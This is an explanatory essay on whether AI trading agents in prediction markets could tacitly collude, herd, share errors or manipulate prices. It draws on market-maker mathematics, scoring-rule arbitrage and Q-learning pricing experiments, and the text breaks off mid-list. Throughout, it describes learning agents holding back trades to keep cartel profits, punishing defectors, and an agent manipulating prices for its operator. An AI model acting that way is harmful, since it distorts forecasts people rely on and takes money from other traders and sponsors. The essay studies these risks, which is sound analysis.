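# Could AI forecasting agents learn to collude or herd in automated markets?

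## What is a forecasting market, and what counts as collusion or herding in one?

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The sum is usually one dollar, so a contract's price lies between zero and one dollar, and traders read it as a probability. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the example of a "Yes" contract trading at $0.60, which suggests a 60 percent chance that the event will happen. People have used such markets to forecast elections, company sales, epidemics and how well films will do.

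The case for reading the price as a probability rests on traders seeking profit. A trader who puts the chance at 70 percent expects the contract to return 70 cents on average, so they buy at 60 cents, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 50 percent sells, which pushes it down. The price settles when nobody with money left to bet thinks it is wrong enough to be worth correcting. This argument holds only when there are a fair number of active buyers and sellers, because a single order can set the price when there are few.

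These markets have grown quickly. Registered US exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Software now trades in them alongside people. In May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts (Galanis 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). The argument about profit assumes that traders compete and that each adds information of its own to the price. Either assumption may fail when the traders are programs that learn from one another's behaviour or run on the same model.

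### Matching buyers with sellers

Most of the money in prediction markets changes hands through an order book, a list of posted offers that nobody has yet accepted. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, a help page from one of the two largest exchanges, the highest bid for Yes is $0.71 and the lowest asking price is $0.74, with 5,010 contracts on sale at that price. A trader who wanted 10,000 at once would buy those 5,010 and have to pay more for the rest. Because a Yes and a No contract together always pay one dollar, a bid of $0.71 for Yes is the same offer as an asking price of $0.29 for No.

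Polymarket, the other large venue, shows visitors the midpoint between the bid and the ask. If the bid is $0.34 and the ask is $0.40, the site displays 37 percent, even though nobody may be able to trade at that price. If the gap is wider than ten cents, it displays the last traded price instead. New contracts are created when, for example, one buyer offers $0.60 for Yes and another offers $0.40 for No. Their payments add up to the dollar that one of them will collect.

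Every trade in an order book needs a counterparty, and why anyone would agree to be one is an old puzzle. As Chen and Pennock (2010) explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, one trader's gain is another's loss, so a careful trader should wonder what a willing counterparty knows and decline to trade. Trading happens anyway because some people trade for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Economists call these people noise traders, and call those who trade on knowledge of the outcome informed traders. In an order book, informed traders' profits come largely from noise traders' losses.

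### A market maker that works by formula

The alternative is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. Polymarket began with one and later moved to an order book. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, considers this pattern natural because a subsidised counterparty is worth its cost while traders are scarce and becomes unnecessary once they arrive. Automated market makers remain common in research. Galanis explains that they suit language models, which act when a program calls them and cannot wait for somebody to accept an offer.

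The standard design is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), devised by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (2007), *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, starts from a proper scoring rule, which pays a forecaster the most, in expectation, for reporting what it believes. A program's "belief" here can simply mean the probability it would act on if it had nothing to gain by pretending. The logarithmic version pays a constant plus b times the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Hanson lets anyone replace the current forecast if they take over the payment due to the previous forecaster. Each trader therefore earns the difference between its own score and the score of the forecast it replaced. The market's sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the last and first forecasts, however many traders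 come in between.

In use, the rule takes the form of shares and prices. Let q₁ and q₂ be the numbers of Yes and No shares that traders hold. The market maker keeps a running total of what traders have paid,

C(q₁, q₂) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of a Yes share at any moment is the cost of the next tiny fraction of one:

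p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

If b = 100 and nobody has traded yet, both quantities are zero, C is 100 ln 2 = 69.3, and the price is 0.50. A trader then buys 40.5 Yes shares. Since e^(40.5/100) is 1.5, the price rises to 1.5/2.5 = 0.60 and C rises to 100 ln 2.5 = 91.6. The trader pays the increase in C, 22.3, which is about 55 cents a share because the price rose during the purchase. If the event happens, the shares pay 40.5 and the trader gains 18.2; otherwise the trader loses the 22.3. The scoring rule gives the same gain and loss directly: 100 ln(0.60/0.50) = 18.2 and 100 ln(0.40/0.50) = −22.3.

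How far should a trader push the price? Suppose it believes that the chance is 0.60 and considers several stopping points.

| Trader moves price from 0.50 to | Gain if the event happens | Loss if it does not | Expected profit at a belief of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.60 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.65 | 26.2 | 35.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.70 | 33.6 | 51.1 | −0.2 |

A trader maximizes expected profit by moving the price to their own probability, whatever that probability is. Each additional fraction of a share costs the current price and is worth, on average, the trader's probability, so buying is profitable until the two are equal. A trader with belief π who moves the price from 0.5 to r has an expected profit of b[π ln(r/0.5) + (1 − π) ln((1 − r)/0.5)]. The derivative with respect to r is b[π/r − (1 − π)/(1 − r)], which is zero only at r = π.

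The number b sets how much trading it takes to move the price. With b = 10, the same move from 0.50 to 0.60 would need 4 shares and cost 2.2. A larger b makes the price steadier but increases the sponsor's maximum loss, which is b ln 2 on a two-outcome market that opens at 0.50, or 69.3 when b is 100. Chen and Pennock call the choice of b "more art than science".

The guarantee covers only a trader who takes part once or who considers only the current trade. A trader who expects to trade again may do better by first moving the price the wrong way, letting others follow, and then profiting from their mistake. AI agents may also depart from the ideal simply because they follow a fixed spending rule. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ran an LMSR market with b = 100 and ten agents, each of which spent a share of its wealth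 equal to the gap between its confidence and the price. An agent with $100 and a confidence of 0.9 would spend $30 at a price of 0.6, regardless of where that left the price. The resulting price depends on the spending rule as well as on what the agents believe.

### Three kinds of AI trader

The oldest experiments in this field use tabular Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). The program keeps a table that scores every action in every situation it can distinguish, such as buying ten units when the price was low last period. After each trade, it moves that action's score towards the profit it made plus an estimate of later profits. It tries many actions at random at first, then mostly chooses the one with the highest score. It doesn't process news or any other text. It also needs a great deal of practice, and the Q-learners in *Is Anyone Enforcing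 the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) played millions of periods.

A language model can also learn by reward. It plays through many simulated markets, and training makes the replies that led to higher rewards more likely. Tran and Yu trained small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this way for about 100,000 periods of play. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports on a 35-billion-parameter model that learned to forecast in prediction-market environments by running its own searches. Its calibration error, the mismatch between its stated probabilities and how often the events came true, fell by 31 percent, while its search attempts per run fell from 3.8 to 2.25. If the reward depends only on how a question turns out, rivals' actions don't affect what the model learns. Some developers now train models directly on trading rewards, according to *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), and a trader's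 profit can depend on how other traders respond.

Other agents have had no training in markets. A developer writes a prompt, and a general-purpose language model responds with a trade. Tran and Yu's prompt described the market in plain words, set the goal of maximising total profit, and showed the last 30 periods and a note the agent had written for itself. It never mentioned competition, collusion or punishment. Galanis put prompted models into prediction markets in groups of three and gave each model private clues about the answer. The term "LLM agent" covers both language models trained in markets and those that are only prompted, so it is worth checking which kind an experiment used. A prompted model's behaviour comes from its general training and its prompt, while a Q-learner's comes entirely from its history of play.

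### Collusion, herding, shared errors and manipulation

In tacit collusion, participants hold back from competing without an agreement, because any who competed harder would end up worse off. Restraint alone doesn't establish collusion, since even a single trader with private information and nobody to collude with does best to release it gradually in an ordinary order-book market, as Chen and Pennock point out. The usual benchmark for competition is therefore the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Tran and Yu also require enforcement, meaning that if one trader takes a larger share, the others must respond in a way that makes doing so unprofitable.

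Some researchers use "collusion" less strictly. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated informed speculators that trade by reinforcement learning and found that the speculators keep profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues call this collusion and trace it to two mechanisms, which Aldridge describes as the threat of punishment and a bias the learners share. Under Tran and Yu's definition, the bias produces only an outcome that resembles collusion. The stricter definition is more helpful because a cartel and a fault in a learning rule call for different remedies.

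Herding means setting aside one's own information to follow what others have done. Its best-known form is the informational cascade, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) illustrates with people who choose in turn whether to adopt something. Ann's private clue is favourable, so she adopts. Bob's clue is favourable too, and he also adopts. Carol sees both of them adopt, and a single unfavourable clue of her own cannot outweigh that, so she adopts whatever her clue is. The next person therefore learns nothing from her choice, and people can keep adopting in this way indefinitely. In a market, a trader herds when its own evidence no longer affects what it does. Paying attention to the price is not herding in itself, because the price reflects other people's evidence and a sensible trader gives it weight.

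Forecasters can also be wrong on the same questions without ever interacting. Begin and colleagues distinguish these shared errors from herding and trace them to how developers train language models, so a crowd of copies may carry little more information than one or two forecasters. This matters for market design, Aldridge explains, because the argument that markets can work well even when individual traders are naive assumes that their mistakes are independent. Agents built on the same model may all err in the same direction.

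Manipulation is trading or speaking in order to move a price away from the trader's own estimate, and one participant can do it alone. The motive may lie outside the market, such as wanting the public to see a particular number, or inside it, such as misleading other traders to profit from them later.

### Ten agents that stop at 0.70

A hypothetical example shows how hard collusion and herding are to tell apart. Traders bet on whether a cargo ship will reach port by Friday, and the odds start even. Ten independent reports then come in, each right about six times in ten, so a favourable report multiplies the odds of arrival by 1.53 and an unfavourable one divides them by 1.53. Seven are favourable and three are unfavourable. The three unfavourable reports cancel three of the favourable ones, and the remaining four raise the odds to about 5.5 to 1, a probability of 0.85. Ten AI agents trade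 in an order book alongside members of the public who sell for their own reasons. None of the agents will pay more than 0.70.

The agents may be right. If two of the favourable reports were copies of a third, only five favourable and three unfavourable reports would count, the odds would be 2.3 to 1, and the correct price would be 0.70. Ten competent agents would all spot the copies and stop at that price, so agreement by itself is not a sign of collusion or herding.

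A shared error would occur if all ten reports were genuine but the agents all ran on one language model that mistook two of the favourable reports for copies. Each agent would make the same mistake on its own and arrive at 0.70.

In an example of herding, ten agents each have one report. The first two to trade have favourable reports and raise the price from 0.50 to 0.70. Of the other eight, five have favourable reports and three have unfavourable ones, but they all assume the price is more reliable than their own report and leave it unchanged. The price therefore reflects only two of the ten reports.

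Agents can collude only if they know what the contract is worth. Here, each of the ten agents has read all ten reports correctly and values the contract at 0.85. Markets like this one open every week, and in each the public sells 1,000 contracts. When all ten agents bid 0.70, each buys 100 contracts and expects to make $15. An agent that bid 0.71 before the others could react would buy all 1,000 and expect to make $140, which is $125 more. It doesn't do this because the other nine would respond by bidding 0.85 in the following weeks, leaving no profit for anyone. Each week of retaliation would cost the agent $15, so nine weeks would outweigh the $125 gain. The ten are colluding if the nine would really retaliate this way, but not if they would keep bidding 0.70 regardless, even though every price and profit up to that point is the same in both cases.

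Or one agent's operator might want people to think the ship will be late, and have the agent offer unlimited contracts at 0.70. The other nine would buy for a while, then stop when they ran out of money or concluded that such a determined seller must know something.

A port manager deciding whether to book a berth sees 70 percent in every version. In the innocent version that figure is right, but in the others it is 15 points too low, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the agents are colluding, a well-funded outside bidder could break the collusion, since the ten agents already know the right probability and are just not bidding the price up to it. If they are herding, asking each agent for its estimate before it sees the price would reveal the evidence they are ignoring. If they are ten copies with the same misreading, all ten would still answer 0.70, so the manager needs a forecaster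 built differently. If someone is manipulating the price, the manager needs to find out who is selling and why. A wrong diagnosis can do harm. Adding ten more copies of the same model to increase competition would leave a shared error in place and make the price look better supported.

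## How could forecasters profit by colluding?

Unlike a cement cartel, traders who collude in a forecasting market have no customers to overcharge, so their extra profit has to come from noise traders, or from whoever subsidises the market or pays for the forecasts. They earn it by withholding or disguising part of what they know, which makes the public forecast less accurate.

### Trading less than competitors would

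Much of the research on informed trading starts from a model in Kyle (1985), *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. An asset's true value is its opening price plus v, which can be negative. An informed trader, whom Kyle calls the insider, knows v and places an order x = βv, where β measures how aggressively it trades on this knowledge. Noise traders place a random order u at the same time. A market maker sees only the total, y = x + u, and moves the price by p = λy, where λ is the price impact, or the price change per unit ordered. The insider earns (v − p)x.

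Every unit in the order trades at the final price, so ordering more raises the price of the whole order. Averaged over the noise, a lone insider's profit is (v − λx)x, which is greatest at x = v/(2λ). An order of that size moves the price, on average, only halfway to the true value. In an LMSR, by contrast, buying more doesn't raise the cost of what the trader already holds, so someone who trades once moves the price all the way to their own probability.

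The insider's profit comes from the noise traders' losses. Kyle's market makers compete with one another, so they set the price at their best estimate of the value given the total order, and they break even on average. Noise trading also hides the insider's orders. If it doubles, the insider trades and earns twice as much, and the price stays equally informative.

Now suppose that two traders know v, as in the version Tran and Yu used, and that v and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1. The first trader's expected profit is β₁[1 − λ(β₁ + β₂)], which is greatest at β₁ = (1 − λβ₂)/(2λ). If both follow that formula, each trades 1/(3λ) per unit of v. The market maker breaks even against two such traders when λ is √2/3, or about 0.47, so each trader's β in the Nash equilibrium is about 0.71. At the same λ, a cartel would act as one trader and order 1/(2λ) in total, or about 0.53 for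 each member.

| With λ held at 0.47 | Both compete | Both hold back | One holds back, one cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order per unit of value | 0.71 each | 0.53 each | 0.53 and 0.80 |
| Average price movement, as a share of the distance to the true value | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| Expected profit per period | 0.236 each | 0.265 each | 0.199 and 0.298 |

Holding back raises the pair's joint profit by one eighth. On a contract that opens at $0.50 and that both traders know to be worth $0.80, the average price would be $0.70 under competition and $0.65 under the cartel, so anyone who reads the price as a forecast would be misled by another five cents. This gap grows with the number of traders, because n competitors move the price n/(n + 1) of the way from its opening level to the contract's value, while a cartel of any size moves it halfway. With ten traders, the average price would be about $0.77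 under competition and still $0.65 under collusion, and the colluding traders would earn three times as much as the competitors.

Who pays for the cartel's extra profit depends on whether the market maker adapts. With λ fixed, noise traders lose the same amount as before and the market maker covers the extra profit, as Tran and Yu acknowledge. The sponsor of an automated market maker with a fixed formula could bear a similar loss. A market maker that noticed the change would raise λ to 0.50, and the cartel would cut its orders to 0.50 each. Joint profit would then be only 6 percent above the competitive level, at the noise traders' expense. The more sensitive price doesn't restore the forecast's accuracy, since it magnifies the noise along with the information. On average, the price still moves only halfway to the true value.

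The analysis so far covers a single round of trading. In Kyle's version with many rounds, a lone insider trades on its information gradually, and when trading is continuous the price reflects all of it by the end. In *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992) find that several traders with the same information race to use it, so the price reveals all of it immediately as the gap between rounds shrinks to nothing. A cartel that traded as one would again release its information slowly. The price could still be right at the close, but the delay would matter a great deal to people who have to act before then, such as a port manager booking a berth.

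Competition doesn't always produce the better forecast. Back, Cao and Willard (2000) studied competing traders whose private information only partly overlaps. They found that from some date onwards, the price would have been more accurate if a single informed trader had replaced them. A cartel whose members pooled all their information might therefore forecast better late in trading than the same traders would if they competed.

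### Agreeing on one report

Instead of using a market, some clients ask several forecasters directly and pay each by a proper scoring rule. Suppose two forecasters each pay a penalty equal to the squared difference between their report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. One believes the event has a 0.4 chance of happening, and the other believes 0.8.

| Reports | Total penalty if the event happens | Total penalty if it does not |
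|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

If both forecasters report 0.6, together they save 0.08 whatever happens. The saving is the sum of the squared distances between each belief and their average, so tripling the disagreement makes it nine times as large. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call this arbitrage, a gain without risk. They proved that for a yes-or-no event, forecasters who disagree can do this under every strictly proper rule, meaning one under which honesty is the only best report. Under the logarithmic rule, the same two forecasters would both report 0.62 and gain 0.18 times b whatever happens.

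Colluding improves the pair's combined score, but one member can still end up worse off. If the event happens, the forecaster who believed 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.16 instead of the 0.04 from an honest report. To leave each of them 0.04 better off, the other forecaster would have to hand over 0.16 if the event happens and receive 0.24 if it doesn't. Each is also tempted to cheat, because either one can lower their own expected penalty by reporting honestly while the other keeps to the agreement. The forecaster who believes 0.4, for example, expects to save another 0.04 by secretly reporting 0.4. Strangers would therefore need a contract or a good deal of trust to collude.

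Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects people's forecasts, pays each person what their own forecast would have earned, submits the average for all of them and keeps the difference. The portal is sure of a profit if any of them disagree, even if it knows nothing about the question, and the forecasters may never learn that they were in a coalition. A company that runs several AI forecasters and receives all their payments makes the same kind of profit if its software averages their answers before submitting them, even if nobody at the company intended to collude.

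From the outside, this looks like herding. A client who receives 0.6 twice can't tell whether the forecasters colluded, one copied the other, or they discussed the question and honestly agreed. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, point out that forecasting projects often put people into small groups to deliberate before they report. Deliberation can improve accuracy, but it also gives people a chance to collude.

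How much the client loses depends on how it uses the reports. If it only averages them, and the forecasters collude by both reporting their average, it still gets 0.6. But it doesn't learn that they disagreed, which might have led it to consult more people. It also can't give more weight to the forecaster it trusts or find out over time which one is better. Collusion can also change the average, because the forecasters have other options. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows that many other collusive reports guarantee a gain too. For this pair, any shared report from 0.56 to 0.63 earns them more than honest reporting, whichever outcome occurs.

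Forecasters can still profit by colluding when they compete for one another's stakes. Chun and Shachter considered rules that reward each forecaster for outscoring the rest and pay out only what the participants put in, so a coalition's gain comes from the forecasters outside it. With many participants and equal stakes, the total gain is largest when the coalition holds half of the money. A coalition of all the forecasters gains nothing because there are no outsiders to take money from.

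### Payment rules that resist collusion

If there are only two forecasters, collusion is easy to prevent by paying each the difference between its own score and the other's. The two payments always add up to zero, so the pair can't profit together. Each forecaster still does best by reporting honestly, because it can't affect the other's score. In a larger group, a few members could still collude to gain at the expense of the rest.

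Freeman and colleagues designed a rule for groups of any size. Let S be the sum of all n reports, rᵢ one forecaster's report, x the outcome (1 or 0) and k an even number. The forecaster receives

(S − n/2)^k + k(x − rᵢ)(S − n/2)^(k−1).

If outsiders' reports are fixed, a coalition's total payment under this formula depends only on the sum of its members' reports, so replacing 0.4 and 0.8 with 0.6 and 0.6 doesn't change it. A higher sum reduces the payment if the event doesn't happen, and a lower sum reduces it if the event does, so the coalition can't increase its payment in both cases. The proof requires every report to be more than a distance ε from 0 and 1, and k to exceed (n + 2)/(2ε).

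That condition makes the rule very expensive. With five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, k must be above 35, and payments could be on the order of 10¹³. The client can scale all the payments down, but then most forecasts earn almost nothing. Suppose k is 36 and the client scales the payments so that five forecasters who all report 0.9 each have about $1 million at stake. Five who all report 0.6 would then each have less than a trillionth of a cent at stake.

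A cheaper alternative in the same paper pays every forecaster the score of the median report. Colluders can't raise that score in both outcomes, and no forecaster should expect to earn less by reporting honestly. But the best and worst forecasters earn the same, so they have little reason to put effort into their forecasts. Freeman and colleagues therefore add a larger payment for reports on the correct side of 0.5.

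Neyman and Roughgarden later found a rule that keeps strict incentives for honesty without limiting the reports. Each of m forecasters receives its own squared-error score minus (m − 1)² times the score of the other forecasters' average report. A further term makes any coalition that shifts its average report lose in at least one outcome. With ten forecasters the multiplier is 81, so each does much worse when the others do well and has a strong reason to keep its evidence to itself. The rule also blocks only guaranteed gains, so forecasters could still collude on reports that each merely expects to be profitable.

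### One shared price

An LMSR market removes the guaranteed gain in a simpler way, because traders take turns moving one price. If S(r) is the logarithmic score of a forecast r, a trader who moves the price from r₀ to r₁ earns S(r₁) − S(r₀), and a trader who then moves it to r₂ earns S(r₂) − S(r₁). Together they earn S(r₂) − S(r₀), which does not depend on the first trader's report, r₁. Likewise, the total earned from any number of successive moves depends only on the starting and final prices.

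Suppose the two forecasters from before trade in a market with b = 100 that opens at 0.50. If the first moves the price to 0.40 and the second to 0.80, together they gain 47.0 if the event happens and lose 91.6 if it doesn't. If they leave the price at 0.60 instead, they gain 18.2 or lose 22.3, so neither final price guarantees them a better result. For a given outcome, their combined result depends only on the last price, and they expect to earn the most by setting it at the probability they jointly believe. Ten traders who all put the chance at 0.80 can expect 19.3 between them, whether one makes the whole move or they divide it into ten. They can expect less if they stop short of 0.80.

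Freeman and colleagues nevertheless list market scoring rules among the designs that allow arbitrage. They rely on a result from Chun and Shachter, which requires that an outsider trade before each member of the coalition and that the outsiders' forecasts not depend on what the members do. Suppose a simple program returns the price to 0.50 before each of the two forecasters trades. Each forecaster then starts from the same price, as if the market scored them separately. If both move the price to 0.62, they gain 18.4 more than they would by being honest, whatever the outcome, and the program's owner pays for this gain. Chun and Shachter admit that these conditions are rather strong, but a trading agent that kept returning the price to its own fixed estimate would meet them. Telescoping also doesn't stop a trader from misleading outsiders.

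### What keeps a cartel together

In the two-trader Kyle market, a cartel member who cheats earns 0.298 in that period instead of 0.265, a gain of 0.033. If its rival competes from then on, the cheater earns 0.236 a period, 0.029 less than it would have earned by colluding. Two periods of these losses outweigh the gain if the cheater values later profits enough. Tran and Yu calculate that, for permanent retaliation to make cheating unprofitable, a dollar of next period's profit must be worth more than about 53 cents today in a cartel of two, and 57 cents in a cartel of three. The same formula gives 75 cents for a cartel of ten.

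To sustain collusion, traders have to expect to meet again. Polymarket's "Up-Down" markets make that easy because traders can meet in one after another. These are markets on how a price will move over a short interval, which *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) treats separately from ordinary yes-or-no questions. Collusion is harder to sustain on a single question with a known closing date. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so everyone expects it then. The threat of punishment therefore fails in the round before too, and so on back to the start. Traders who also meet in other markets can punish cheating there. Kalshi's market-maker and liquidity incentive programmes, which *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) cites, may encourage this by keeping the same firms active across many questions.

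The members also have to notice a breach. A public order book helps, since a bid of $0.71 stands out at once when everyone else is bidding $0.70. Kalshi publishes its order book and trades in data feeds that programs can read. In Kyle's market, the members see only the total order. When the true value is one standard deviation from the opening price, one member's cheating raises that total by only 0.27 standard deviations of the noise. If the members retaliated whenever the total was so high that noise alone would produce it one time in twenty, they would catch the cheating about one time in twelve. They would need to pool evidence from about 90 rounds to have a four-in-five chance of catching someone who cheated every time.

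Real prices contain noise of this kind too. *Polymarket-v1 Database* measured how prices in 6,223 markets responded to unexpected bursts of orders. The typical lasting effect was 0.15 percentage points and the typical temporary one was 0.18, so a member watching only the price would struggle to distinguish a rival's extra trading from temporary price pressure. An informed outsider could also set off a false alarm. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) explains that a large order moves the price because other traders can't rule out that the buyer knows something.

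Anonymous trading makes it harder for a cartel to identify a member who cheats. Kyle gives anonymity and the strong temptation to cheat as reasons to assume that an insider can't commit to a trading plan. A cartel can still punish an unidentified cheat if all its members go back to competing, though this also hurts the members who didn't cheat. Dou and colleagues analyse a strategy of this type, in which informed traders hold back until the price moves far from the level they expect and then compete. They prove that it can work only when there is little noise and when many investors trade without regard to information, which keeps prices away from true values. The price must be informative enough to reveal cheating, but the members' own trades must move it little enough to leave a profit. These conditions can't both hold when there is more noise or when prices are more accurate. The strategy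 is easier to sustain when traders are fewer and more patient. Where it can't work, the learning bias is the remaining explanation for why programs hold back.

Punishment deters only traders who have a share in the cartel to lose. An outsider who knows the true value can take the profit that the members leave behind, and the members can do little to keep such traders out of a market open to anyone with money. A limit on how much each account may hold would weaken this threat. Without such a limit, the members need information that others lack or can't get cheaply. If anyone can rent the same language model and give it the same news, the members may have little advantage to protect.

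## Do reinforcement-learning algorithms learn to collude in pricing and trading?

In simulations, pairs of programs that learn by trial and error end up pricing and trading much as a cartel would. This happens even though neither program starts out with any information that cheating on a cartel brings retaliation, and each may record nothing about its rival except how the rival affects its own profits. Economists dispute the reason, and the answer determines whether the same thing could happen in a prediction market.

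### How a Q-learner learns

Each score in a Q-learner's table, called a Q-value and written Q(s, a), estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking action a in situation s and choosing well afterwards. After each period, the program updates only the score for the pair it has just tried:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, s′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum is the highest Q-value for that new situation. The discount factor ρ sets how much later profits count, and the learning rate α sets how far one result shifts the estimate. If α is 0.15, ρ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5.0, the program might earn 0.30 and arrive in a situation whose best action has a Q-value of 5.2. That result gives a value of 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24, and the estimate moves 15% of the way toward it, from 5.0 to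 about 5.04.

A program that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never correct Q-values that were too low for the other actions, so Q-learners make random choices at first. A common rule for phasing out this exploration sets the share of random choices at e^(−βt) after t periods. If β is four in a million, the program still chooses at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2 percent after a million.

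Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best actions for a single program in an environment with fixed rules, if the program keeps trying every action often enough. The proof doesn't cover two Q-learners facing each other, because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Researchers therefore have to run simulations to see what behavior the two learners settle into.

### Two firms setting prices

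In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms. In each period, both programs simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the two prices from the previous period. Each program therefore had 225 possible situations and 3,375 Q-values, one for each price in each situation. The competitive price was about 47 percent above cost, and a monopolist's markup would have been about twice as large. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate.

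The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0 percent, the competitive level, to 100 percent, the monopoly level. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the programs reached between 70 and 90 percent. They reached 85 percent in the combination the researchers studied most closely, and that figure fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

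High prices alone could mean that the programs had never learned that undercutting is profitable. To check, the researchers waited until learning had finished and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and then both gradually raised their prices, usually returning to the old level within five to seven periods. When both had settled on a price of 1.78, for example, the other program cut its price to about 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program forced to cut its price earned less profit than it would have without the cut.

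After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next period. This looks like punishment and is hard to explain as a disturbed system drifting back to rest. Control runs support this interpretation. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that neither could respond to a price cut, profits fell nearly to the competitive level. Profits also fell when the programs gave little weight to later profits. With a discount factor of 0.35, they got only 16 percent of the possible gain, most of which could be due to rounding to the available prices.

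Each program's behaviour was an exact best reply to the other's in only about half of the runs, although the average loss from falling short was just 0.2 percent. Collusion was weaker when another firm entered and left the market at random. The gain dropped below 60 percent, and the punishments became mild enough that cheating was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

### Strategy or failure to learn?

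Waltman and Kaymak reported in 2008 that Q-learning programs choosing how much to produce held back output, which raises prices. The programs held back even more when they had no memory of past actions, although without memory they couldn't retaliate against a rival for producing more. Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign that the programs might have failed to learn their best strategy rather than learned to collude.

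Critics have since raised the same doubt about the pricing experiments. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute the high prices to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated algorithms. A survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), cites a finding that Q-learners that explore enough do not collude. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) showed that the updating rule also matters. An ordinary Q-learner learns only about the price it charged. When the program also calculated what every other price would have earned, the simulated market came much closer to competition. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel studied how Q-learning works and saw no immediate reason to expect it to collude easily, according to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024).

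Calvano and his co-authors replied in 2023 by distinguishing genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain high prices, from spurious collusion, in which the programs have merely missed a profitable price cut. The forced price cut is good evidence that their own result was genuine, because a program that had only overlooked undercutting would have no reason to lower its price after a rival did. However, the test examines programs that have stopped learning, and the critics are asking whether they stopped too soon. *Learning to Charge More* proves a calculable lower bound, under certain conditions, on the chance that Q-learners lock in high prices once experimentation ends. Such programs could have learned to punish price cuts and still charge high prices because of when exploration ended. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) goes further and disputes that the punishments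 deter anyone.

### Moving the experiment into a trading market

Collusion is harder in trading than in pricing because traders can't see their rivals' orders, only a price that noise trading also moves. Dou and colleagues used a repeated version of Kyle's market model. In each period, two speculators trade a new asset that expires at the end of the period, and both know exactly what it will pay.

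Dou and colleagues also added investors who pay no attention to news. These investors buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above, without asking why it has moved. The market maker sets a price that balances the cost of holding unsold stock against the error in the price. If the inattentive investors respond strongly to price, the market maker can pass most orders on to them, and the price is roughly

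p = average value + (total order)/ξ,

where ξ measures how strongly they respond. If they hardly respond, the market maker concentrates on working out what the orders reveal about the asset, as in Kyle's original model.

Before trading, each speculator's program receives the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. With 10 possible values, 31 price levels and 15 order sizes, its table has 46,500 entries. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each market setting and continued each until neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

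In a market with many inattentive investors (ξ = 500) and very little noise, the two programs gained about 75 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. Their profits were only about 10 percent above the competitive level, because a perfect cartel of two earns just one eighth more than two competing traders. Each program made about 54 per period, nearly all at the inattentive investors' expense.

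Dou and colleagues define price informativeness as the variance of the informed orders divided by the variance of the noise. They found that more collusion made prices less informative, the market less liquid and pricing errors larger. They show these effects mostly in charts, but their rough size can be estimated from the profit figure. If both programs hold back equally, the price moves on average 58 percent of the way from the asset's average value to its true value, compared with 67 percent under competition, and informativeness falls by about 23 percent. A contract that opens at $0.50 and is worth $0.80 would trade at about $0.675 instead of $0.70. The loss of accuracy is modest, but it always biases the forecast towards the starting price.

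### Collusion through a price trigger

When noise was low, the programs learned to hold back until a price moved too far and then compete, the strategy that Dou and colleagues had analysed in theory. Economists call it a price trigger. The researchers describe how a program with no concept of a rival can arrive at it:

1. Early on, both programs choose mostly at random. Aggressive orders earn more against a rival that trades at random, so they get high Q-values.
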